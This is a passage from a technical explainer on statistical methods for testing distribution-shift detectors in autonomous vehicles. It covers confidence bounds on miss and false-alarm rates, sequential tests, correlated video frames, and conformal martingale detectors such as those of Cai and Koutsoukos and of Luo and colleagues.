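A tight bound on misses is also worthless if the detector raises too many false alarms. The 99 crash runs give an upper bound of 3.0% on the miss rate of the time-to-collision monitor that alarmed in every run at the intersection. By the same method, the 33 safe runs give a lower bound of 91% on its false-alarm rate.

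If a requirement covers both error rates, each 95% bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can reach almost 10%. Calculating each bound at 97.5% confidence keeps the combined risk at or below 5%. A 5% target for each error rate then requires 72 shifted episodes without a miss and 72 normal episodes without a false alarm, instead of 59 of each.

### Wald, Wilson and Bayesian intervals

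The best-known interval for a proportion is the Wald interval, which relies on the normal approximation. Its one-sided upper bound is

p̂ + 1.645 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the observed error rate. If there are no errors, p̂ is zero, the square root is zero, and the bound is zero too. A single test drive without a miss would "prove" a miss rate of 0%, and so would ten thousand. The formula fails because it estimates the uncertainty from the observed rate, and an observed rate of zero leaves no variation from which to estimate it.

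The Wald interval is unreliable even when a test produces errors. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often it covers the true rate. When the true rate is 0.5%, a two-sided 95% interval covers it 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one error, which make up about 15% of all tests. Their interval just reaches 0.5% at 591 trials and just falls short at 592. A common textbook rule allows the Wald interval if the expected numbers of errors and non-errors are both at least 5, but Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still be 87.5% or lower under this rule, even in very large samples.

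The Wilson interval, from 1927, also uses the normal approximation, but it calculates the uncertainty from the candidate value of p rather than from p̂. With no errors, its one-sided bound solves p = 1.645 · √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives p = 2.71/(n + 2.71). This bound is above zero and shrinks as the number of episodes grows.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each error rate is before the test. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the distribution after x errors in n episodes is Beta(a + x, b + n − x), and the upper bound is its 95th percentile. Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior Beta(1, 1), under which every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. Brown and colleagues prefer the Jeffreys prior Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight near 0 and 100%. The uniform prior gives the same upper bound as the exact method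 with one more error-free episode.

The table compares the one-sided 95% bounds. The last column shows how many episodes without a miss each method requires for a bound of 5% or less.

| Method | 0 misses in 59 | 1 miss in 59 | 20 misses in 100 | Episodes without a miss for a 5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% | 4.5% | 26.6% | 1 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 3.2% | 6.4% | 27.2% | 38 |
| Wilson | 4.4% | 7.2% | 27.3% | 52 |
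| Bayesian, uniform prior | 4.9% | 7.7% | 27.5% | 58 |
| Exact | 5.0% | 7.8% | 27.7% | 59 |

At 20 misses in 100 episodes, the choice of method hardly changes the bound. At one miss in 59, a team using the Wald bound would conclude that the detector meets a 5% requirement, but every other method in the table gives a bound above 6%.

Statisticians who compare these methods tend to recommend against the exact interval. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and favour the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples. The exact interval is wider than necessary on average because error counts are whole numbers, so its chance of missing the true value usually can't be exactly 5% and has to be lower. For tests of language models, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. In their simulations with 100 test items, 95% Wald intervals covered the true value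 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage.

That advice applies less well to accepting a shift detector. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, whereas a detector worth installing should have a miss rate close to zero. They also judged two-sided intervals, and Brown and colleagues warn that one-sided intervals can behave differently. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% has a 14% chance of getting through 38 shifted episodes without a miss, so a team that accepts detectors on the Jeffreys bound runs almost three times the intended risk. With Wilson's 52 episodes, the risk is 7%. Brown and colleagues propose a modified Jeffreys interval that replaces the upper limit with the exact one when there are no errors.

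They also make an exception for users who need coverage never to fall below the stated level, as is normal for a safety requirement. The exact bound is therefore the natural choice for a pass-or-fail decision, and it needs only seven more episodes than Wilson's at the 5% level. The Wilson interval is fine for describing an error rate when no decision depends on it.

If an earlier version of the detector went through hundreds of tests, a Bayesian prior based on those results, instead of a uniform or Jeffreys prior, can reduce the number of new episodes needed. This reduction depends on the assumption that the new version behaves like the old one, which the team has to justify separately.

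### Planning for a good detector to pass

A test with 59 episodes and no permitted misses gives a bad detector little chance of passing, but it can also fail good ones. A detector with a true miss rate of 1%, a fifth of the permitted 5%, passes with probability 0.99⁵⁹, or 55%, so almost half of such detectors would fail. To pass 94% of the time, a detector would need a true miss rate of 0.1%.

The test's statistical power is the chance that a detector with a true miss rate below 5% passes. Allowing a few misses increases the power, provided the test is long enough to keep the bound at 5%. All four plans in the table are long enough.

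| Episodes | Misses allowed | Passes if true miss rate is 5% | Passes if it is 2% | Passes if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 44% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 55% | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 4.9% | 63% | 93% |

The plan with the fewest episodes may therefore be a poor choice. If a team expects a miss rate of about 1% and would lose months of work after a failed test, 153 episodes are better than 59. If it expects 2%, even a 153-episode test has more than a one-in-three chance of failing, and improving the detector may take less effort than testing it for longer.

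Because the 59-episode test has limited power, a detector that fails it may well meet the requirement. The failure means only that the test didn't demonstrate this. The team can improve the detector or plan a larger test with new episodes. It can't validly add episodes to the failed test and recalculate the bound, because the calculation assumes that the number of episodes was fixed in advance.

### Four accidents out of eight

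In the CARLA pedestrian test by Guerin and colleagues, the detector prevented about 4 of the 8 accidents in 53 runs. Although 53 runs may seem reasonable, 8 accidents are too few to estimate the prevention rate precisely. The two-sided 95% interval, which is appropriate because both ends matter here, runs from roughly 16% to 84%. The lower end is the prevention rate at which 4 or more successes in 8 would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the rate at which 4 or fewer would. Estimating the rate to within about 10 percentage points would take nearly 100 accident runs, or around 640 runs in total at the same accident rate.

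The interval is only an illustration because the 53 runs are not a random sample. Guerin and colleagues chose the image disturbances and their strengths themselves. A binomial interval describes the error from drawing a limited number of trials at random from a population of conditions. If researchers choose the conditions by hand, it can't describe how the detector would perform on the road. Running the same twelve disturbances hundreds more times would narrow the interval, but the conditions would still be hand-picked.

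### Comparing two detectors on the same episodes

A team choosing between two detectors will usually run both on the same recordings or simulated episodes. This removes much of the noise, since the same fog bank is difficult for both. But the two results for each episode are then related, so the team has to compare them pair by pair. Comparing the two confidence intervals as if they came from separate tests ignores this relationship.

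McNemar's test (1947) compares two detectors using only the episodes on which they disagree, because episodes that both catch or both miss don't favour either one. If the two miss rates are equal, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either detector. The test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be under that assumption.

If detector A misses 20 of 100 foggy drives and detector B misses 12 of the same 100, the two could disagree on anywhere from 8 to 32 drives, depending on how many misses they share.

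| | Missed by both | Missed by A only | Missed by B only | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses mostly overlap | 11 | 9 | 1 | 2% |
| Misses overlap less | 6 | 14 | 6 | 12% |

In the top row, B does better on 9 of the 10 drives where the detectors disagree, which is fairly strong evidence that B misses less. The bottom row has the same totals but gives only weak evidence. A publication that reports only the two miss rates therefore doesn't give readers enough information to judge the difference.

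If two detectors disagree on five or fewer episodes, the test can't reach the usual 5% significance level, even if every disagreement favours the same detector. Six disagreements that all favour the same detector give a p-value of about 3%. Two good detectors may disagree on only a few episodes in a hundred, so comparing them can take more episodes than setting a confidence bound for either one.

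Comparing many detectors requires more test episodes. Six detectors form 15 pairs, and with 15 tests at the 5% level, a false discovery becomes likely. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs, which lowers the level to 0.33% per pair. To show a significant difference, a pair then needs at least ten disagreements, even if all of them favor the same detector. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking robot controllers, notes that such corrections can greatly reduce statistical power because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates.

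A fair comparison also has to cover both kinds of error. Detector B may miss fewer foggy drives only because its threshold is lower, in which case it probably also raises more false alarms. The team should run McNemar's test on the shifted episodes to compare misses and on the normal episodes to compare false alarms. Both detectors must be tested on the same episodes. If an alarm makes a simulated car brake, the rest of the run differs between the detectors, so it's better to switch off the fallback and run both detectors on the same drive.

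### Stopping when the results look good

Test results come in one at a time, and teams can be strongly tempted to extend a test after a miss. Suppose a team plans 59 episodes with no misses allowed, and one miss occurs. According to the sample-size table, 93 episodes with one miss would also give a 5% bound, so the team drives another 34. If a second miss occurs, it continues to 124, and after a third, to 153. At each stage, the team calculates the exact bound correctly, and it stops as soon as the bound reaches 5%.

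Each stage on its own has at most a 5% chance of passing a detector with a true miss rate of 5%. Over four stages, however, the probability that the detector passes at one of them is 10.6%, more than double the stated risk, and further extensions would raise it. The final bound is identical to one from a planned test of the same length, so someone who sees only the final counts can't detect the problem. *AnyRank* describes the same effect in robot testing and links it to p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until the result looks significant. Snyder and colleagues warn that researchers can do this by accident when they add trials to an inconclusive test.

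The simplest remedy is to write down the number of episodes and the permitted number of misses before the test, and then follow the plan. Stopping early after a failure is harmless because further episodes can't change the result. In the 59-episode plan, the test fails at the first miss.

A sequential design allows the team to look at the results after every episode, because its stopping rule takes the repeated looks into account. The classic version is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Phan and colleagues apply to false-negative and false-positive rates. The team chooses an unacceptable miss rate p₀ and a good one p₁. It also chooses α, the permitted chance of passing a detector at p₀, and β, the permitted chance of failing one at p₁. After t misses and f episodes without a miss, it calculates the likelihood ratio

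R = [p₁ᵗ · (1 − p₁)ᶠ] / [p₀ᵗ · (1 − p₀)ᶠ]

The ratio R measures how well one rate fits the results so far relative to the other. The detector passes once R reaches (1 − β)/α and fails once R drops to β/(1 − α). The test continues while R is between these two values.

With p₀ = 5%, p₁ = 1%, α = 5% and β = 10%, the detector passes once R reaches 18 and fails once R falls to 0.105. Each episode without a miss multiplies R by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each miss multiplies it by 0.2. The detector therefore passes after 71 episodes with no misses, 111 with one miss and 151 with two. It fails if the second miss comes within the first 25 episodes or the third within the first 65. Each miss raises the number of episodes needed to pass by about 40, whereas a single miss ends the test under the fixed plan that allows none.

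A detector with a true miss rate of 1% needs about 100 episodes on average to get a decision, and it passes a little over 90% of the time. The fixed plan with similar power needs 153. A perfect detector needs 71 episodes instead of 59 because the test allows a detector to continue after a miss. Wald's limits keep the two risks only approximately at α and β. Raising the passing limit from 18 to 1/α = 20 guarantees that the risk of passing a bad detector is at most 5%, and adds two episodes at each stage.

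The test may run for a long time if the detector's true miss rate lies between the two chosen rates, for example at 2% or 3%, because such a detector is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. In the study by Phan and colleagues, the two rates were only 0.2 percentage points apart and both risks were 1%. Of their 126 tests, 11 ended within 1,000 samples, but 10 needed more than 10,000. Their simulations could easily produce that many samples, which would be impossible on a test track. Snyder and colleagues set a maximum number of trials in advance. If the evidence is still too weak at that point, the test ends without a decision.

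One method for comparing two robot controllers needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports using 25% to 35% fewer simulated runs than a fixed plan of 2,000. These figures come from comparisons of success rates, so they don't apply directly to a detector with a miss rate near zero, where a confidence bound needs dozens of episodes even if the detector misses nothing.

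A sequential test also supports a narrower conclusion than a confidence bound does. When it stops after 71 episodes without a miss, the team may conclude that the miss rate is below 5%. The exact formula would give 4.1% for the same count, but the team can't claim that figure because the formula assumes that the number of episodes was fixed in advance. A bound that remains valid whenever the test stops requires a method built for that purpose, and will be somewhat wider than the exact one.

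## False alarms in continuous driving

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame alarms on six ordinary frames a minute, or 360 an hour, if the camera records ten frames a second. To alarm on only one ordinary frame an hour, it would need a rate of 1 in 36,000. A few short test episodes can't show whether a detector comes close to that rate, so engineers also have to estimate how often false alarms occur per hour of driving.

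Counting alarm frames overstates the number of interruptions, because an odd-looking bridge may trigger thirty in a row while the car slows down only once. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, therefore count events. Their monitors predict whether the car's planned path will come too close to another road user, rather than detecting shift, but the counting rule works for any detector. A run of consecutive alarm frames is one event, and the event is false if no hazard occurs during it or in the next 3 seconds. On nuScenes recordings, the better of their two monitors warned of 34% to 54% of the hazardous stretches, depending on which software planned the path, at a rate of one false alarm every two minutes. At one false alarm every 30 seconds, it warned of 71% to 84%.

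Lowering the threshold can merge neighbouring alarms into one long event, so the event count may fall while the detector gets worse. For example, a detector that alarms on every frame has only one event per recording. Reports should therefore also give the share of driving time spent in alarm.

### Requiring several alarms

A common remedy is to act only when the detector raises an alarm on several frames in a short window. Suppose it has a 1% chance of raising an alarm on each ordinary frame and a 50% chance on each shifted frame, independently of other frames. At ten frames a second, the rules compare as follows.

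| Rule | False alarms per hour | Mean time to alarm after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Any alarm frame | 356 | 0.2 s |
| 3 of the last 5 frames | 0.21 | 0.7 s |
| 3 frames in a row | 0.036 | 1.4 s |

Requiring three positive detections in a row before raising an alarm reduces false alarms from one every ten seconds to one every 28 hours. It also adds 1.2 seconds of delay, during which a car at 100 km/h covers 33 metres.

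The three-in-a-row rule removes far fewer false alarms on real video, because whatever makes one frame look odd is usually still in view in the next. Suppose ordinary frames still raise an alarm 1% of the time, but 90% of alarm frames are followed by another. The 360 alarm frames an hour then form 36 streaks averaging ten frames each. The rule removes only the streaks of one or two frames, leaving 29 false alarms an hour. Requiring 30 frames in a row would reduce that to 1.7 an hour, but any alarm would then come at least 3 seconds after the shift. This is probably why the same filter did so little in the highway test of Cheng and colleagues, where most of the safe test runs that had a false alarm without the filter still had one with it.

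A stricter threshold also delays alarms. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the detector with the best AUROC took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm after the anomaly began, with its threshold set at the highest score in a held-back set of normal data. Choosing the fastest detector isn't safe either, because a detector that alarms at random is also quick. When the anomaly was a lag in the observations, the fastest detector took 73 steps and the best-ranking one took 323, but the fastest had an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance.

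### Why frames from one drive are not separate evidence

Clustering affects the precision of the estimate as well as the number of alarms. In a test with 50 episodes of 200 frames, the frames within an episode show the same street under the same sky and mostly repeat one another. Using n = 10,000 in the formula for a confidence interval would therefore make the interval too narrow.

The design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965, measures how much the repetition costs. If each episode has m frames and ρ is the correlation between the alarm results of two frames from the same episode, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than for independent frames by the factor

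1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 200 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7. The test's 10,000 frames therefore give about as much information as 10,000 / 60.7 ≈ 165 independent frames. If the detector alarmed on 5% of the frames, the standard error of that rate is 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for 10,000 independent frames.

Recording new drives adds far more information than extending existing ones. With 50 episodes of 400 frames instead of 200, the test is worth 166 independent frames, and longer episodes couldn't raise that figure above 50/0.3, or 167. Recording the original total of 10,000 frames as 100 episodes of 100 nearly doubles the figure, to 326.

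The formula assumes that any two frames from an episode are equally correlated, whereas in a long recording the correlation fades with time. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, work out the uncertainty for such recordings. In their setting, engineers set a threshold on one stretch of a time series and count how often the next stretch exceeds it. The standard error is

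σ · √(1/n + 1/m)

where n and m are now the numbers of frames in the calibration and test stretches. The quantity σ² adds up the covariances between the alarm results of frames at every distance in time. For independent frames it is just α(1 − α), where α is the intended false-alarm rate.

Suppose engineers set the threshold on one hour of driving so that 5% of frames raise an alarm, and in the next hour 6% do. If frames were independent, the standard error would be 0.16 percentage points and the increase would be very strong evidence of a change. But if the correlation between alarm results in neighbouring frames is 0.9 and decays geometrically as frames get further apart, the variance of the alarm rate is 19 times as large. The standard error is then 0.71 points, so an increase of one point could easily be due to chance.

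To estimate σ², Zhai and colleagues cut the calibration stretch into blocks, compute the alarm rate in each, and measure how much it varies between blocks. With few blocks this estimate is unreliable, so the interval must be wider. With ten blocks, a 95% interval extends 2.38 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96. They also show that when the correlation fades very slowly, the realised rate may not follow a bell curve, and the formula above no longer applies.

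### Resampling whole episodes

When a test consists of separate episodes, the bootstrap avoids the need to estimate ρ. This method, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, draws new samples from the data with replacement and recalculates the result for each one. For driving data, it should draw whole episodes with all their frames, so that each new sample preserves the correlation within episodes.

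Xiong and colleagues calculate 95% intervals on nuScenes, whose 6,019 test frames come from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. They draw 150 scenes with replacement, keep every frame of each scene drawn, calculate the metric, and repeat this 2,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. They keep the alarm thresholds fixed, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from choosing those thresholds on the same scenes.

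A second test, run in a simulator, shows that the number of scenes matters more than the number of frames. It produced 28,025 frames, but all of them came from variations on 14 scenes. For the simpler of the two monitors, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 62.5% to 87.7%. On nuScenes, with about a fifth as many frames but 150 scenes, the interval was narrower, from 77.7% to 86.4%.

With few drives, the bootstrap interval can be misleading as well as wide, because the method only resamples the drives in the test. If ten drives produce no false alarms, every bootstrap sample also has none, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The exact binomial upper bound on the share of drives with a false alarm is 26% in that case. If all the false alarms come from one drive in ten, 35% of the bootstrap samples leave that drive out and show a rate of zero. For a small number of drives, it is safer to count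 how many had any false alarm and use the exact bound.

### False alarms per hour

For a vehicle in continuous use, the rate that matters is usually the number of false-alarm events per hour. If events occur independently at a constant rate λ, the number in T hours follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−λT). Setting this chance to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound

λ = 3.0/T

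The rule of three also applies to continuous driving, with hours in place of episodes. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm per 100 hours takes about 300 hours of driving with no false alarms. If one occurs, the requirement rises to 474 hours, and if two occur, it rises to 630.

The nuScenes test set of Xiong and colleagues contains 50 minutes of driving. A detector that raised no false alarms in it could still have a true rate of up to 3.6 false alarms an hour. Xiong and colleagues say that a rate of one per hour can't be measured on so little data.

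If the test contains city and motorway driving in the same proportions as real use, the bound applies to the average rate over that mix. The bound fails when false alarms cluster in time. Suppose the true rate is one per 100 hours, but all the false alarms fall on one day in 40, when the sun is low and the road is wet. A test of 300 hours, at 8 hours a day, lasts about 38 days and has a 40% chance of containing no false alarms, instead of the 5% used in the formula. Spreading the hours over several vehicles and seasons reduces this risk, while driving one car round the clock for two weeks increases it.

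### From unusual frames to a running bet

A filter that counts alarm frames treats a slightly odd frame and a very odd one alike. Stream detectors instead add up the evidence as frames arrive. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, one of the best-known examples for vehicles, Feiyang Cai and Xenofon Koutsoukos built two detectors of heavy rain for a simulated emergency braking system. In this system, a neural network uses the camera image to estimate the distance to a stopped car, and a controller brakes based on that estimate.

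Both detectors first compute a nonconformity score, a number that is higher for more unusual images. One uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it with some randomness. Its score is the squared error between the image and the reconstruction. The other uses a network trained to map normal images close to a central point, and its score is the squared distance between the mapped image and that point.

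The next step turns the score into a p-value, which is the share of calibration images that score at least as high:

p = (number of calibration images with an equal or higher score) / (number of calibration images)

Cai and Koutsoukos used 2,040 calibration images. If 20 of them score at least as high as a new frame, the frame's p-value is about 0.01. For frames that resemble the calibration images, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A frame that scores higher than all 2,040 images gets a p-value of zero, which breaks the next step. About one ordinary frame in 2,041 would score that high, or one every 102 seconds at 20 frames a second. The usual correction adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value.

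The detectors then combine N p-values into a martingale, which is easiest to understand as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the next p-value will be small. With a betting parameter ε between 0 and 1, each p-value multiplies the money by ε · p^(ε−1). At ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.81 cuts it to 0.56. If p-values are evenly spread, the factor averages exactly 1, so the bet is fair and the gambler expects no gain. To avoid having to choose ε, the detectors average over all its values:

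M = ∫₀¹ ∏ ε · pᵢ^(ε−1) dε

The autoencoder version redraws each frame N times and calculates a p-value for each copy. It then feeds the logarithm of M into a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that E. S. Page proposed in 1954:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln M_{t−1} − δ)

The sum S grows only while ln M exceeds the allowance δ, and the detector alarms when S exceeds a threshold τ. The other version takes one p-value from each of the last N frames and alarms when ln M exceeds τ.

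### What Ville's inequality promises

In 1939 Jean Ville proved that a fair gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt seldom gets rich. For any C above 1,

P(M_t ≥ C at any time t) ≤ 1/C

This holds because a gambler who stops on reaching C still has at most 1 on average, so at most 1/C of such gamblers ever reach C. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies this to conformal p-values, which are obtained by ranking new data against reference data as above. If the data are exchangeable, a detector that alarms when M reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

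This guarantee is much stronger than a 1% false-alarm rate per frame because it covers the whole drive, however long it lasts. If the vehicle resets M to 1 at the start of every half-hour drive, at most one drive in 100 should have a false alarm, or about one per 50 hours. Limiting false alarms to one per 100 hours requires C = 200.

Other methods bound the average time until a false alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) recommends bounding the chance of any false alarm when one would have unacceptable consequences, and the average time when occasional false alarms are tolerable. It adds that a good average isn't enough by itself. For example, a detector that gives a false alarm immediately in half of its runs and after 200 hours in the rest averages 100 hours, but would be unsuitable for a car.

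Ville's inequality does not limit misses. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a drastic change after which the p-values remain evenly spread, so the martingale does not tend to grow. Detection can also be long delayed because the martingale's value, M, shrinks during ordinary driving, by about 18% per frame at a fixed ε of 0.5. From a starting value of 1, three frames with p = 0.01 are enough to raise M above 100. After 100 ordinary frames it takes 15 such frames, and after ten minutes of ordinary driving at ten frames a second it takes 723, or 72 seconds.

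Cai and Koutsoukos avoid this by using only a short window or a sum that can't fall below zero, but they give up the guarantee for the whole drive. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) keeps the guarantee and starts a new betting strategy at every step, so that one has always just started when the shift comes. The delay still grows with the logarithm of the length of the normal period, which the paper proves no method of this kind can avoid. In its experiments, the delay depended only weakly on that length. The theory assumes that conditions change once and then stay the same, so it doesn't cover fog that thickens or comes and goes.

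### Results for the rain detector

Cai and Koutsoukos report results for twelve combinations of detector and settings on 108 normal and 92 shifted episodes. No combination missed a shifted episode, so the upper bound on the miss rate is 3.2% for each. False alarms and delays varied across combinations.

| False alarms in 108 normal episodes | Upper bound on false-alarm rate | Settings with this result | Mean delay |
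|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 6 | 13 to 20 frames |
| 1 | 4.3% | 3 | 12 to 21 frames |
| 2 | 5.7% | 3 | 15 to 18 frames |

These bounds are optimistic. Cai and Koutsoukos chose τ and δ by searching for a mean delay under 25 frames, and they describe no separate set of episodes for that search. Selecting only the six settings without a false alarm would add more selection bias. A fair bound would require fixing one setting beforehand and testing it on new episodes.

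The episodes are also very short. In a typical one, the car stops after 7 seconds. If the others last about as long, the 108 normal episodes amount to under 13 minutes of driving. The bound of 2.7% per episode looks reassuring, but by the Poisson formula, no false alarms in that time is compatible with up to 14 an hour, which would make the car undrivable.

At 20 frames a second, the mean delays range from 0.6 to just over 1 second from the moment the rain leaves the training range. A car at 100 km/h covers 17 to 29 metres in that time. Many alarms could still be much later than the mean. One of the settings without errors has a mean delay of 18.65 frames, and from that mean alone, up to 42 of the 92 alarms could have come 2 seconds late or more. The published figures don't show how many alarms came too late for braking, so the 3.2% bound covers only episodes with no alarm at all.

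In a second test, attackers painted lines on the road to mislead a network that steers the car. The detectors caught all 105 attacks, so the upper bound on the miss rate for such attacks is 2.8%. Only 69 of the attacks caused a crash. In the other 36, the detectors correctly detected a shift, but a team counting only crashes would call those alarms false.

### Recency prediction

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) replaces the p-value with a test of whether a small neural network can tell new images from old ones. The method takes one random image from each episode. The network receives the image from the new episode and an old one that it has not trained on, in random order, and guesses which is more recent. If nothing has changed, no network can do better than chance. If the light is fading or the lens is getting dirty, the network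 can learn to recognise the new images. It trains again after every episode, so it can detect shifts that nobody anticipated.

After n guesses, of which S were correct, the martingale is

M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)ⁿ

A correct guess multiplies M by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. The detector alarms when M reaches 100, so by the argument above it should have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Reaching 100 takes at least 13 correct guesses in a row, or 15 guesses if one is wrong.

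The main test used a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway by camera as evening falls. Over 100 trials, recency prediction raised an alarm after 14.5 episodes on average, close to the minimum of 13. The older method, a conformal martingale, needed 161 episodes when it measured distances between raw images, and it never raised an alarm in 34 of the trials. The claim that recency prediction is up to 11 times faster comes from this comparison. When the martingale instead measured distances between features from a pretrained network, it needed 37 episodes, which made recency prediction only 2.6 times faster. On a standard set of small photographs with JPEG compression as the shift, recency prediction was slower than the martingale, needing 313 images against 117.

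On the runway, detection speed determined whether the alarm came before the aircraft began to fail consistently, at about 6:20 pm in simulated time. Recency prediction gave its alarm at 5:12 on average, the version with pretrained features at 5:30, and the version with raw images at 7:25, about an hour too late.

The detector missed no shifts in 100 trials, which would normally put an upper bound of 3.0% on the miss rate. But every trial replays the same simulated evening, so the evidence is much weaker than 100 different evenings would provide. In 300 trials without a shift, the detector raised 2 false alarms, a rate of 0.7% with an upper bound of 2.1%. These trials draw on a shared pool of recordings, which weakens this evidence too. The test is consistent with the 1% guarantee but too small to confirm it, so confidence in the guarantee has to come from the mathematics and its assumptions.

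A fleet operator can use Luo and colleagues' method to learn that conditions are drifting away from the training data while there is still time to retrain the module or restrict where the vehicles drive. The method needs at least 13 episodes before it can alarm, so it can't trigger a safety response within an episode, and Luo and colleagues say it isn't meant to.

### What correlated video does to the guarantees

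Both methods rely on exchangeability, which means that reordering the data doesn't change its joint probability. Consecutive video frames aren't exchangeable because their order matters, and anyone watching a drive would notice if its frames were shuffled.

Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that neighbouring frames are correlated and that the p-values in their window may not be independent. They argue that frames in a short window differ mainly by random noise, so their order carries little information. That may be true, but the frames also have to be exchangeable with the calibration images. Ten nearly identical frames of an unusual lorry can all look strange compared with the calibration set, whatever their order.

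The effect can be very large. One of their error-free settings uses a window of 10 frames and a threshold of 14 for ln M. If frames were independent and the p-values evenly distributed, at most one window in 1.2 million would reach that threshold by chance, which is at most 0.06 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second. By definition, about 1% of ordinary frames have a p-value of 0.01 or less. If these frames come in half-second runs of ten, every run pushes ln M to at least 19, and the detector raises 72 false alarms an hour.

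The autoencoder version has the same problem within a single frame. Its N p-values come from N copies of one image, so if the image is unusual, they all tend to be small. The martingale then counts one piece of evidence N times. In one of the published normal episodes, a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly makes the p-values drop until the car has passed it. The detectors may still work well in practice, but their thresholds are tuned in the ordinary way, so only tests on whole drives can establish the false-alarm rate.

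Recency prediction largely avoids correlation within a drive because it uses only one image from each drive. If it were applied to every frame, it would raise a false alarm almost immediately. The network would train on the last few frames, recognise the same street in the next one, and make 13 correct predictions in 1.3 seconds at ten frames a second.

Correlation between drives can still cause false alarms. Ville's inequality requires each guess to have a 50% chance of being right given all the earlier guesses, not just on average. Suppose the network guesses right every time in half of all weeks and wrong every time in the other half. Each guess is then right half the time on average, yet M passes 100 in half of the weeks. A lemma in the paper states the result for any exchangeable sequence of guesses, but the guesses in this example are exchangeable, so that condition is too weak. Independent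 episodes, each compared with a fresh old image, meet the stricter condition, but a week of rain after a dry spell doesn't, even if the training data contain plenty of rain. An alarm that week would correctly indicate that the order of the data matters, but the operator would be wrong to take it as a sign of unfamiliar conditions.

### Methods for dependent data

Even independent frames cause a problem if the detector compares them all with one fixed calibration set. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, give the exact correction. Suppose there are 99 calibration scores. The first new frame has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of them. If it does, the calibration set probably lacks high scores by bad luck, and the chance for the next frame rises to 2 in 101. After three such frames in a row it is 4 in 103. In general,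 with n calibration scores, the chance that frame t takes rank j is

(1 + number of earlier frames with rank j) / (n + t)

Kuang and Xia's correction, which bets against these probabilities instead of the fixed 1/(n + 1), restores Ville's guarantee for independent frames but not for video, where frames are dependent. They also prove that a fixed calibration set limits how well any method with such a guarantee can detect a shift.

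Correlation between frames may raise the error rate of an ordinary threshold only slightly if the calibration set is long enough. In simulations by Barber and Pananjady (2025), *Predictive inference for time series*, a threshold was calibrated on the earlier part of the same time series. The error rate at the next time point exceeded its target by an amount roughly proportional to t/n, where t is how far back the dependence reaches and n is the size of the calibration set. The paper also proves a bound of this kind for a broad class of time series. If dependence lasts 20 seconds, or 200 frames, and the calibration set has 10,000 frames, t/n is 2%.

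That result concerns the average chance of an alarm on a single frame. Alarms can still cluster, and the result doesn't limit the chance of at least one alarm during a drive. When frames are correlated, the average false-alarm rate per frame therefore still holds fairly well, but the guarantee for a whole drive no longer applies.

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumptions about the data. It raises or lowers the threshold after every time step, depending on whether there was an error, so that the long-run error rate settles at a target. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses it to predict collisions of simulated race cars. With an adjustment step of 0.01 and a starting level of 5%, the average error rate over T time steps is guaranteed to be within 96/T of the target. At ten steps a second,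 this margin is still 16 percentage points after one minute, and it takes 16 minutes to shrink to one point. The method also needs the correct answer after every step. A car can check a predicted path a few seconds later against where the other vehicle went, but it has no such check for a pedestrian it never detected.

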